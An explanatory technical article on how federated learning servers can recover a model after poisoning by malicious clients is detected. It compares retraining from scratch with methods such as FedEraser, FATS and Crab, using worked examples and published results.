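# Recovering a federated model after malicious clients are identified

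## How a federated model is poisoned and what recovery must achieve

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, cars, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a server, which merges the changes it receives. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and WeBank, a Chinese online bank, uses the method to predict credit risk.

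The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, and a malicious client can send changes that damage the model for everyone. A server that detects the attack can exclude the client, but it still has the damaged model. It can train a new model without the malicious clients, rebuild the model from records it kept during training, or try to repair the damaged model directly. Researchers have studied these options only since about 2020.

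### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, describe a round in the form that most work on recovery shares:

1. The server broadcasts the current global model, w(t), to the clients. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters.
2. Each client i measures the model's error on its own data and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would have to move to raise that error fastest.
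3. The client sends the gradient to the server as its update, gᵢ.
4. The server combines the n updates with an aggregation rule, A, and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · A(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. In many systems, clients take several steps locally and send the difference between their model and the global one. This flips the sign in the formula but doesn't affect the rest of the discussion. The server may also select only some of the clients in a given round.

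Three aggregation rules appear throughout the literature. FedAvg averages the clients' updates, weighted by how much data each client has. The median rule takes the middle value of the updates for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

The median and trimmed mean are designed to limit attacks, since a single extreme value can shift an average by any amount but barely changes a median. They work against a few attackers, but *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that they fail when attackers are numerous or when honest clients hold very different data. When the data differ that much, honest updates also vary so widely that a malicious one is hard to distinguish. FedAvg is also vulnerable because it weights each update by how much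 data the client reports, and a client can lie about that amount.

### Two kinds of attack

A malicious client may be a genuine device that an attacker has taken over, or a fake one that the attacker registered. It can follow the training procedure on falsified data, or skip training and send whatever numbers serve the attacker's purpose.

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. The standard example is the Trim attack, in which the attacker computes malicious updates that push the aggregate as far as possible from where it would otherwise have gone. It was designed for the trimmed mean but also works against FedAvg and the median. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The poisoned model classified 31.3% of test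 images correctly, against 84.5% for a model retrained without the attackers.

A backdoor makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a chosen trigger, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. In the same work, 6 of 20 clients attacked a model that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added a white 3×3-pixel square to the bottom-right corner of a tenth of their training images and relabelled those images as one chosen digit. The finished model gave that digit for 99.8% of images with the square. It was right on 97.8% of clean images, the same as the retrained model, so a check of ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the attack. Backdoor attackers often also multiply their updates so that averaging with the honest majority's updates does not remove the backdoor. Cao and colleagues used a factor of ten on MNIST.

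Some targeted attacks need no trigger. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) studies cars that jointly train a model to classify road surfaces from camera images. Malicious cars relabel their images of "uneven" roads as "smooth" without altering the images. Other cars that use the trained model then misclassify uneven roads as smooth.

### What the detector supplies, and when

Recovery starts from the list of clients that a detector flags as malicious. Cao and colleagues designed their method to use that list without any information about how the detector produced it. The list may omit attackers or include honest clients. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that existing detectors flag many honest clients, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks happen together.

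The list also tends to arrive late. An honest client with unusual data can send odd updates too, so a careful detector waits for a pattern. FLDetector, a widely used method from 2022, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client only if the predictions fail over several rounds. FedTrident keeps a rating for each client, lowers it after a suspicious update, raises it after a clean-looking one, and excludes the client once the rating falls to a set minimum. Waiting protects honest clients from a hasty ban, but an attacker stays in the system while the evidence builds up, and any of its updates that pass for honest go into the model.

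Sometimes malicious clients are identified only after training has finished. Jia and colleagues start from an input that the deployed model has misclassified and work backwards through saved checkpoints, scoring each client by how much its updates contributed to the error. They do this after training because detection during training can miss malicious clients. FLDetector, for example, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, so it can miss a client that follows the training procedure faithfully on poisoned data, because that client's updates are consistent.

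The server can't tell from a list of malicious clients when the attack began. Cao and colleagues point out that without knowing this, the server may be unable to return to an earlier, clean model.

### Why dropping the flagged clients does not clean the model

Excluding a client stops its future updates. Its past ones remain in the model, and they have also changed what the honest clients sent.

A model with a single parameter w illustrates this. Let w start at 0, let η be 0.5, and let the server take a plain average. Client A's data fit best at w = 8 and client B's at w = 12, so A sends w − 8 and B sends w − 12. With only these two clients, w would settle at 10. Client C is malicious and tries to lower w. Each round, it sends a number large enough to cancel the other two and reduce w by 2.

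| Round | w at the start | A sends | B sends | C sends | w at the end | w at the end if C had never joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8 | −12 | +32 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −10 | −14 | +36 | −4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −4 | −12 | −16 | +40 | −6 | 8.75 |

Suppose the detector flags C after round 3. Dropping C leaves the model at −6, when honest training would have reached 8.75.

The server has kept A's and B's updates, so it could reset w to 0 and replay only those. Their averages were −10, −12 and −14, which would take w to 18, well past the 10 that A and B would reach without C. The replay overshoots because, from round 2 onwards, A and B computed their updates from a model that C had already moved. A's −12 in round 3 was correct for w = −4, but without C, w would have been 7.5 by then and A would have sent −0.5.

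Subtracting C's contribution does not work either. C's three updates moved w by −18 in total, and undoing that gives 12, which honest training would not have produced either. Only the round 1 updates are clean, because all three clients computed them from a model that C had not yet altered.

(With the median rule, the server would have used A's −8 in round 1 and moved to 4. That is far less damage, but the model would still not be at the 5 that A and B would have reached alone.)

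In the toy example, if training continued without C, A and B would pull w back towards 10 within a few rounds. A large network may take much longer to recover, and if it has a backdoor, the honest clients have no triggered images with correct labels to counteract it.

In real networks, the replay fails badly. In *Federated Unlearning*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) call the problem "forward coupling": each round's starting model carries information from every client, including the one to be removed. They took a CIFAR-10 model trained by 20 clients, removed one that was not an attacker, and added up the stored updates of the other 19. The resulting model was 40.8% accurate. Correcting the directions of those updates with a little fresh training raised accuracy to 56.2%, close to what full retraining achieved. Cao and colleagues tried the plain replay after real attacks, typically with a fifth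 of the clients malicious, and got models that did little better than random guessing.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery should aim for the model that the server would have had if the flagged clients had never taken part. Retraining from scratch with the remaining clients produces such a model, apart from the randomness in any training run, so the literature compares other recovery methods against it. Cao and colleagues set two goals. The recovered model should be about as accurate as the retrained one, with any backdoor equally weak, and the clients should do much less work than retraining requires.

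They measure work by counting the rounds in which a client has to compute a fresh update. Retraining for T rounds requires T such updates from each client, so a method that needs only T′ saves a fraction (T − T′)/T of the work. In their MNIST experiments T was 2,000, which is a heavy demand on a phone. Other papers report the time in seconds or the volume of communication. A slow recovery also prolongs the period in which nobody can safely use the compromised model, as Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedUP*.

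Accuracy needs more than one measure. The test error rate, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong, suits untargeted attacks but is nearly useless for backdoors, as the white-square example showed. For backdoors, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

How to interpret a low attack success rate depends on which test images are counted and how accurate the model is otherwise. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and a perfect model ignores the trigger. If the test includes images that truly belong to the attacker's chosen class, the model will label them correctly, and its attack success rate will be 10%. Cao and colleagues exclude those images, so the same model would score zero. Under their definition, a rate of 10% could come from a model that guesses at random, but in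 an otherwise accurate model it would suggest that some of the backdoor survives. The test error rate distinguishes the two cases. In one of their MNIST experiments, retraining reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1%, with a test error rate of 7%, which fits neither random guessing nor a surviving backdoor.

The third measure, the membership inference rate, comes from privacy research. It is based on a test that uses the model's answers to particular examples to infer whether the model was trained on them. This often works because models tend to perform better on their training examples than on new ones. Zhao and colleagues report how often the test succeeds on the malicious clients' data. A rate near 50% is no better than guessing, and their retrained MNIST model scored 48.3%. Liu, Ma and colleagues instead report precision (the share of examples identified as training data that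 really were) and recall (the share of the real training examples that the test finds), so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

This measure is indirect evidence of recovery from poisoning because it shows whether the model retains information about certain data, not whether the poisoning still affects the model's behavior. An attacker who makes up updates may have no training data for the model to retain.

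### Recovery and deletion on request

Most of the methods in this field belong to federated unlearning, which developed in response to a privacy problem. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, but a trained model may retain traces of that data. Recovery from poisoning and unlearning for privacy both aim to remove a client's influence, and Cao and colleagues describe recovery as a form of unlearning. The two tasks differ in what the server can expect of the client.

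*Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) relies on the cooperation of a client that has asked for deletion and so wants the procedure to succeed. The departing client runs training in reverse to raise the model's error on its own data, while keeping the model close to the average of the other clients' models. It sends the resulting model to the server, and the remaining clients train it for a few more rounds. The method cut communication by a factor of 5 to 24 compared with retraining, and the server did not have to store any client's updates. The method would be unsafe with a hostile client, because the attacker would supply the starting point for the new model.

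The two cases also differ in who must be able to verify the removal. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is whoever requested it. A deletion request comes from the departing client, who knows exactly which data should be gone. After an attack, the request comes from the server, which has never seen the malicious data and may not know what the trigger looks like.

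Attackers can also target the recovery procedure itself. Romandini and colleagues describe clients that repeatedly provoke detection, so that the server keeps interrupting training to unlearn them and the model never converges. They propose a minimum gap between recoveries, such as ten rounds, after which the server handles all new detections together.

Attackers often come in groups, whereas a deletion request usually concerns one client. Cao and colleagues test recovery with as many as 40 malicious clients out of 100. Any malicious clients the detector misses stay among the remaining clients and can send poisoned updates again whenever the server asks for new ones.

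## The case for retraining without the flagged clients

To retrain from scratch, the server discards the poisoned model, sets new starting parameters and repeats all of the training with only the remaining clients. In the one-parameter example, this gives the column 5, 7.5, 8.75. Clients A and B compute every update from a model that C has never influenced, so neither C's updates nor its effect on theirs can affect the new model.

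This is true whatever the attack was. The server needs no stored history, and it doesn't need to know when the attack began, what the trigger looks like, or whether the attackers falsified data or made up numbers. The argument holds for any loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Proofs for methods that need less computation often assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks.

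Attackers may also gain less from provoking their own removal if the server retrains the model. *FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which malicious clients request removal to damage the model for honest clients with similar data. The attack's precision was 0% against retraining and 21% to 29% against three approximate methods.

Retraining can't produce a better model than the remaining clients' data and the aggregation rule allow. Cao and colleagues found that when clients' data differed very widely, even the retrained model had a high test error rate, because the aggregation rules perform poorly on such data even without an attack. Retraining also removes only the data named in an unlearning request, so poisoned data that nobody has flagged stays in the training set. *BadFU* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that works through unlearning requests, and tests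 it against retraining as well as approximate methods.

### Fewer rounds with more work in each

The drawback is that every remaining client has to repeat all T rounds. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, so retraining the other 80 for 2,000 rounds takes 160,000 client updates.

An obvious way to reduce communication is to have clients train more between messages. By default, each client in these experiments trained on one mini-batch (a small random sample of its data, here 32 images) per round. Cao and colleagues increased the number of mini-batches per round and counted the rounds until the test error rate stopped improving. They compared this count with that of their own method, FedRecover, in which the server estimates most client updates instead of requesting them.

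With up to about 30 mini-batches per round, retraining needed more communication than FedRecover. At 50 mini-batches per round, it needed 35% less communication but over 30 times the computation, because running 50 mini-batches in 65% as many rounds takes 50 × 0.65, or 32.5, times the work.

Extra local work has diminishing returns because each client trains towards the model that suits its own data. If clients train for long between messages, their models diverge, and the average may not suit any of them. Doing more computation to reduce communication could still make sense for a few hospitals with idle servers and a slow connection, but on phones computation is scarce too.

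### Rapid retraining

Making each step more effective can also save rounds. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) restart the model and retrain it on the remaining data, but change how clients calculate their steps.

Ordinary gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every parameter. Newton's method also uses curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. It takes short steps where the loss curves sharply and long ones where it is nearly flat. The Hessian matrix, which holds all the curvatures, has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need a trillion entries.

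Liu and colleagues keep only one number per parameter, the average of its squared gradients over the client's examples. This is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, a standard stand-in for the Hessian. To steady the estimates, they use running averages of the gradient, m, and of the curvature, v. Leaving out a scaling factor for batch size, each parameter then moves by

w ← w − η · m / v

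With 10 clients and at most 2% of the data deleted, this was 7.1 times faster than ordinary retraining on CIFAR-10 and over 9 times faster on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Each round took about as long, so the speedup came from needing fewer rounds.

Some of that gain may have little to do with unlearning. The baseline was plain gradient descent, and the new rule closely resembles Adam, a widely used optimiser that also adapts the step for each parameter. The improvement would probably be smaller on a server that already trains with Adam.

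The tests were also easy, since the clients held equal shares of the data and none of them attacked. In *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the method on data that differed between clients and saw accuracy fluctuate widely on three datasets, which they attribute to the diagonal approximation. They also class the method among those that can't fully remove the deleted data. That criticism seems misplaced if the server restarts from fresh parameters, because a poor curvature estimate could then make training slow or unstable but could not reintroduce the deleted data.

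### Retraining only the affected groups

The server can also limit how far each client's influence spreads by splitting the clients into groups and training a separate model for each group. When it removes a client, it retrains only that group's model and keeps the others, which never depended on the client. With ten equal groups, removing one client takes a tenth as much work as full retraining.

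Cao and colleagues point out that retraining only the groups that contain flagged clients saves little when those clients are spread across many groups. Suppose 100 clients form ten groups of ten, and 20 clients chosen at random turn out to be malicious. Each group has a 9.5% chance of containing none of them, so on average about nine of the ten groups must retrain. An attacker who can place one client in each group needs only ten clients to force full retraining.

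Separate groups also learn from less data. Wen and colleagues deal with this by merging the groups in stages. Small groups train first. The server then averages the models of several groups to start a larger one, and repeats this until one group contains every client. It saves each group's model. To remove a client, it retrains only the groups that contained that client, one per stage.

With 512 clients and groups that merge in pairs, training has nine stages. Removing one client means retraining groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. If every stage lasts equally long, this takes 1,022 units of client work. Repeating all nine stages for everyone would take 9 × 512 = 4,608 units, about 4.5 times as much.

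The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of attackers grows. If one client in five is malicious and the attackers are spread at random, the remaining clients have to redo about 83% of the work. Nearly every group of 16 or more clients contains an attacker, so from that stage on almost nothing can be reused.

Merging also complicates ordinary training. When Wen and colleagues merged groups without further precautions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapsed after each merge. They restored it by combining groups whose updates pointed in different directions and by adjusting how long each group trained. Accuracy then reached 64.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary FedAvg.

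These precautions weaken the claim that the method is equivalent to retraining from scratch. The server chooses the groups and the number of rounds using every client's updates, including those of clients it later removes, and reuses both choices when it retrains. Retraining would therefore remove an attacker's data but keep the effect of its updates on those choices.

### FATS and exact unlearning

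Tao and colleagues redesign training so that the server can often remove a client without retraining. Their method, FATS, relies on the randomness of training. The server randomly picks clients and the clients randomly pick mini-batches, so the same data could lead to many different models, some more likely than others.

Unlearning is called "exact" if, after a client is removed, every possible model is exactly as likely as if the server had trained without that client. The same must hold for the records that the server and clients keep. Exact unlearning needn't reproduce the parameters of a particular retraining run, since two retraining runs would also differ from each other.

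To measure how much one client matters, they use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events Z of |P(Z) − Q(Z)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. Training is ρ-stable at the client level if removing any one client shifts the distribution of outcomes by at most ρ. The two distributions then overlap by at least 1 − ρ, so in principle the server can keep its existing model in at least that share of cases and recompute only in the rest.

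FATS achieves this by using each client rarely. In each of R rounds, the server draws K of the M clients, with replacement, and averages the models they return. The stability parameter is

ρ = K · R / M

which is also the number of times the server expects to draw any given client during the whole of training. With 1,000 clients, 10 draws per round and 50 rounds, ρ is 0.5, and a client has a 39% chance of ever taking part.

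To remove a client, the server checks its records. If it never selected the client, it keeps the model as it is. Otherwise, it goes back to the first round in which the client took part and retrains from there without that client. For w removals, the probability that the server must retrain at all is at most ρ · w.

Skipping recomputation for clients that never took part in training saves computation when a person wants their data deleted. It helps much less with recovery from poisoning, because a client that never took part can't have poisoned the model. A detector that examines updates can only flag clients that sent some, and removing any of those clients triggers recomputation.

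The server can still keep the rounds before the first flagged client appeared, which saves work if the attackers joined late but very little if they were there from the start. In the example above, with a fifth of the clients malicious and all participating attackers flagged, there is an 89% chance that the first round included one, in which case recomputation would start from the beginning.

The restriction on ordinary training is severe. ρ is below 1 only if the server draws each client less than once on average. A second parameter, ρₛ, is the average number of times training uses each example, so ρₛ = 1 amounts to a single pass over the data. The MNIST training of Cao and colleagues amounts to more than 100 passes.

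The average squared gradient would be zero at a perfect stopping point, but its guaranteed theoretical bound includes a term proportional to 1/√(ρₛMN), where N is the number of examples per client. More data makes this term smaller, but more training does not remove it.

In the experiments, FATS was about as accurate as FedAvg before any removal, and sometimes more accurate. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, Tao and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so there was presumably less left to learn. FATS must also store past global models, local models and mini-batches. A lighter version stores only a record of which clients took part, and restarts training from the beginning whenever a removed client appears in that record.

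*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training in which clients never compute a gradient. Each client shifts the model slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures the difference in error. The client reports only that difference and the seed that generated the direction, which greatly reduces communication.

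One version of their method also adds random noise to each update, which sometimes lets the server keep an update that used deleted data. The client calculates how likely the recorded noisy update was with the old data (p) and with replacement examples (q). It keeps the update with probability min(1, q/p). Otherwise, it corrects the update, and training resumes from there. The methods cut total unlearning time by up to 56.1% compared with retraining.

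This method is a poor fit for malicious clients. It removes individual examples, and each client must keep enough data to continue training. It also relies on clients to keep honest records and run the test themselves. For repeated requests, the proof covers only those that don't depend on earlier results, but a detector flags clients based on the updates.

Exact-Fun, an earlier method that *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) uses for comparison, rounds the model's parameters to coarse values and retrains only if removing data would change the rounded model. This method too saves computation only when the removed data had little effect on the model, and attackers try to change the model.

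### Practical objections

Even if the server's operator is willing to retrain from scratch, it may not be able to get the clients to take part again. Ten banks with their own data centres could probably repeat a training run. Phones and small sensors have limited batteries and connections, and their owners may not agree to do the same work twice. Large models can take weeks to train, so the wait for a safe model may be long. If the detector flags more clients after that, the server has to start again.

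If the detector missed any attackers, retraining also lets them attack again in all T rounds, while a method that requests fewer new updates gives them fewer opportunities.

The hardest obstacle is that some honest clients may have left. As *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* notes, retraining relies on all the remaining clients being available. People replace their phones, and organisations leave partnerships. If a hospital that supplied most of the examples of a rare disease has left, the retrained model will be free of the attackers' influence but will also lack what the original learned from the hospital's data. The server may still have the hospital's updates, but retraining from scratch does not use them.

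## The case for recalibrating stored updates

Liu, Ma and colleagues showed that simply adding up the stored updates again gives a poor model, and they developed a method, FedEraser, to correct the updates. They posted it as a preprint in 2020 and published it in 2021. It was the first method for removing a client from a federated model without full retraining, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

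An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, so it has a direction (which way the parameters should move) and a length (how far). After an attack, the stored directions are unreliable, so in FedEraser the server keeps the old lengths but asks the remaining clients for new directions. A client can find a rough direction with less training than a full update requires, which is part of how FedEraser saves computation.

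### How FedEraser works

During training, the server stores the clients' updates from every Δt-th round. To remove a client, it returns to the initial model and goes through the stored rounds in order. Each one takes four steps:

1. The server sends its current reconstructed model to the remaining clients. They train it briefly on their own data and return new updates.
2. The server calibrates each client's stored update by giving it the direction of the new one.
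3. The server averages the calibrated updates, weighting each client by how much data it has.
4. The server adds the average to the model and moves on to the next stored round.

If U is the stored update and Û the new one, the calibrated update is

Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û / ‖Û‖

where ‖U‖ is the length of U, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a model has two parameters and a client's stored update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Brief training on the reconstructed model gives (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. Dividing the new update by its length leaves the direction (0.8, 0.6), and multiplying by 5 gives (4, 3). The model moves as far as it did originally, but more of the movement now goes into the first parameter.

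The first stored round needs no calibration, because the honest clients' updates from that round are still clean.

The printed formula for step 3 contains an extra factor of 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of clients. The weights already add up to one, so with 20 clients the extra factor would make every step 19 times too short. Liu and colleagues describe the step as a weighted average, as in ordinary federated learning, so the factor is probably a misprint.

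FedEraser's calculation uses nothing that the flagged client sent, and the server needs neither that client's cooperation nor any knowledge of the attack. But the remaining clients have to take part, as they do in retraining. If one is absent, the server still has the lengths of its old updates but can't get new directions for them.

### The fourfold speed-up

FedEraser saves work by keeping only one round in every Δt and shortening the local training in the rounds it keeps. If each kept round uses a fraction r of the original local training, the speed-up over retraining is Δt / r. Liu and colleagues kept every second round and halved the local training, which gives a speed-up of 2 / 0.5 = 4.

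If the original training had 100 rounds with 10 local passes in each, every remaining client would need 1,000 passes to retrain. FedEraser would need 50 rounds of 5 passes, or 250. The measured speed-ups were close to this fourfold reduction, from 3.4 to 4.8 times depending on the dataset. They depend on skipping rounds. When Zhao, Li and colleagues ran FedEraser for as many rounds as the original training, it took longer than retraining.

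Skipping rounds also means the model takes fewer steps. Each stored update covers the movement of a single round, and the server doesn't lengthen it to make up for the skipped rounds. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the interval grew on two datasets. On shopping records, going from every round to every tenth round raised test accuracy from 80.1% to 92.1%.

Accuracy on the removed client's data also rose, from 81.3% to 93.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that at long intervals some of that client's influence may remain in the model. But accuracy rose by almost the same amount on both sets of data, so a simpler explanation is that the model improved at the task overall. It is unclear why fewer steps should produce a better model.

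### Results without attackers

The main experiments used 20 clients and removed one. They covered four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | FedEraser's accuracy | Difference from retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict from census records whether a person earns over $50,000 | 85.3% | 0.8 |
| Purchase | Sort shoppers into two groups by what they buy | 94.3% | 0.6 |
| MNIST | Read handwritten digits | 98.6% | 0.5 |
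| CIFAR-10 | Classify small colour photographs | 56.2% | 0.5 |

These differences are small, though the CIFAR-10 models were weak. In a separate experiment that varied the number of clients, FedEraser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 32.4% with five clients and lower with more, so the 56.2% may depend heavily on the set-up.

FedEraser also came close to retraining on the membership inference test. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the test scored 0.951 against the original model and 0.629 against FedEraser's, slightly below its score against the retrained model. On Adult, the scores were 0.714 for the original model, 0.563 for FedEraser's and 0.571 for the retrained one.

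In the last layer of the Adult models, FedEraser's weights pointed an average of 4° away from those of the retrained model. When the server replayed the stored updates without calibration, the angle was 10.6°.

Liu and colleagues mention poisoning as a reason to remove clients, but they tested no attack, and every client they removed was honest. Unlike an honest client, which changes the other clients' updates only a little, an attacker may change them a great deal, including their lengths.

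### How an attack distorts the stored lengths

In the one-parameter example, A's data fit best at w = 8 and B's at w = 12. A's updates had lengths 8, 10 and 12 in the three poisoned rounds, whereas in honest training they would have shrunk from 8 to 3 and then to 0.5. A's and B's updates grew every round because C kept moving the model away from their best fits.

Suppose the server stored all three rounds and now applies FedEraser, with clients that always report the correct direction:

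| Round | w after retraining | w after plain replay | w after FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 18 | 12 |

In round 2, A's and B's updates both still raise w, so calibration changes nothing and the model overshoots. By round 3, w is 11, which is too high for A and too low for B. A's new direction is therefore downwards, so its update largely cancels B's.

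FedEraser does much better than plain replay here, but w is still further from 10 than it would be after retraining. At w = 11, an honest update from A would have length 3. The server instead scales it to length 12, the length of the update A sent when C had driven w down to −4, and steps that long keep the model from converging.

FedEraser does not quite turn into retraining when clients do their full amount of local training (r = 1), although Liu and colleagues write that it does. The steps would still have the stored lengths, which more local training does not correct.

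The example exaggerates the problem because it has only one parameter, so an update's direction is just a plus or minus sign. In a network with millions of parameters, the direction carries most of the information in an update. Only experiments can show how much an update's length matters in practice.

### FedEraser after real attacks

Several groups have since tried FedEraser on models with backdoors. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Federated Unlearning*, compared it with fine-tuning, in which the remaining clients continue training the poisoned model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left the backdoor almost intact, with an attack success rate of 93.5%, while FedEraser lowered the rate to the same level as retraining. FedEraser also matched retraining on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers. Going back to the initial model seems to be what removes the backdoor.

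The results are less uniform when the clients' data differ. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) planted a backdoor through one client in ten and varied how many classes of images each client held. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also used ten clients, with data distributed very unevenly among them. Zhao, Li and colleagues distributed data evenly but made 6 of 20 clients malicious.

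| Test | Data | Attack success rate: FedEraser / retraining | Accuracy: FedEraser / retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10.4% / 10.4% | 81.0% / 79.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, same mix of classes for every client | 1.6% / 2.2% | 68.3% / 51.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 9.8% / 4.7% | 45.4% / 50.7% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, very uneven | 12.6% / 0% | 78.3% / 80.0% |
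| Zhao, Li and colleagues | MNIST, even | 1.1% / 0.3% | 91.8% / 97.8% |

The first row's 10.4% probably reflects test images that truly belong to the attacker's class, since the retrained model has the same rate.

In the second row, FedEraser beats retraining by 17 percentage points. Pan and colleagues trained the original model for 2,000 rounds but capped recovery at 200, so the retrained model was probably far from fully trained. This is the best evidence that stored lengths are useful, because the server got much further with them in the same small number of rounds.

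That advantage disappeared when each client had only two classes of images. A client that trains briefly on pictures of cats and lorries returns an update whose direction suits those two classes. Retraining has the same problem, but FedEraser also scales each direction by the length of an update from an earlier run, when the clients may have disagreed in different ways.

The 12.6% that Li and colleagues found is harder to explain. FedEraser starts from a clean model and takes the direction of every update from honest clients, so only the stored update lengths could carry over the attacker's influence, and lengths alone seem unlikely to preserve a backdoor. The retrained model misclassified a fifth of ordinary images but put no triggered images in the attacker's class, so simple misclassification doesn't easily explain the result either.

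Membership inference results are similarly puzzling. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 57.3% for FedEraser on CIFAR-10, against 50.3% for retraining. After a Trim attack on MNIST, Zhao, Li and colleagues measured 69.3% against 48.3%. The reconstructed models were never trained on the removed clients' data, so the higher rates are unexpected. Possibly the long steps make the model overconfident on all inputs, and the test treats that confidence as a sign of membership. Running the same test on data that no client used would help check this explanation.

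Distorted update lengths can't fully explain the accuracy FedEraser loses. If they were the main problem, FedEraser should recover better from a backdoor than from an untargeted attack, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged and so shouldn't make honest clients' updates much longer than usual. Zhao, Li and colleagues found the reverse. FedEraser's model was 95.3% accurate after the untargeted Trim attack and 91.8% after the backdoor, while retraining gave 97.8% in both cases.

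Researchers promoting their own methods ran all of these tests except the comparison with fine-tuning, and they may not have looked hard for FedEraser's best settings.

### Crab

FedEraser stores updates at fixed intervals, regardless of how important those rounds were, and always restarts from the initial model. Jiang, Shen and colleagues consider both choices wasteful in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). Their method, Crab, uses the same calibration formula but stores updates more selectively and starts from a later model when possible.

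**Choosing rounds.** The server divides training into windows. A window ends once the model's loss has fallen by 10% from where it stood at the start of the window. Within each window, the server measures how much the model's predictions changed from one round to the next and keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest changes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p that the earlier model gives to the possible answers with the probabilities q that the later one gives:

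KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

Suppose there are two possible answers. If the model's predicted probabilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is about 0.51. If they go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.92, 0.08), the divergence is about 0.0025. The server would store the first round and discard the second.

**Choosing clients.** In each of those rounds, the server stores only the 70% of clients whose updates agree best with the aggregate, G. It measures agreement by cosine similarity:

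cos(g, G) = (g · G) / (‖g‖ ‖G‖)

This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

Once a detector has flagged some clients, the server restarts from the latest stored model that they had not affected too much. To find it, the server estimates the influence in each round of the clients whose updates it stored, using the differences between those updates and the previous stored aggregate, weighted by how much data each client has. It then repeats the estimate without the flagged clients. A model's sensitivity to the flagged clients is the size of the resulting change, summed over all stored rounds up to that model. The server picks the latest model whose sensitivity is at most β = 0.3 times the accumulated influence of the other clients.

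For example, suppose the other clients' influence in four stored rounds is 10, 6, 5 and 2, and the flagged clients contribute 2 in each round.

| Stored round | Sensitivity so far | Others' influence so far | Threshold (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 23 | 6.9 |

The sensitivity first exceeds the threshold in round 4, so the server returns to the model from round 3. It then goes through the later stored rounds as in FedEraser, using the remaining clients' new updates for direction and scaling them to the lengths of the stored updates.

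Starting from a later round preserves useful honest training from the early rounds, when poisoning has often done little damage. But the server gives up FedEraser's clean starting point, so whatever the attackers contributed up to the chosen round stays in the model unless later training removes it. Jiang and colleagues call Crab "certified" because they prove a bound on how far the recovered model can be from a retrained one.

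### What Crab recovered

Jiang and colleagues simulated 20 clients that trained for 40 rounds with FedAvg, with 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious. The backdoor's trigger was again a white square, and the attackers' target class was 0.

With 10% of the clients malicious, the backdoor had little effect on ordinary accuracy. With half of them malicious, accuracy on MNIST fell to 46.69%. Crab raised it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for retraining. In the same setting, Crab reached 78.97% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 46.61% on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell to around 10% on all three datasets, which is about what one would expect without a backdoor, because Jiang and colleagues included images that truly belong to class 0 in their count.

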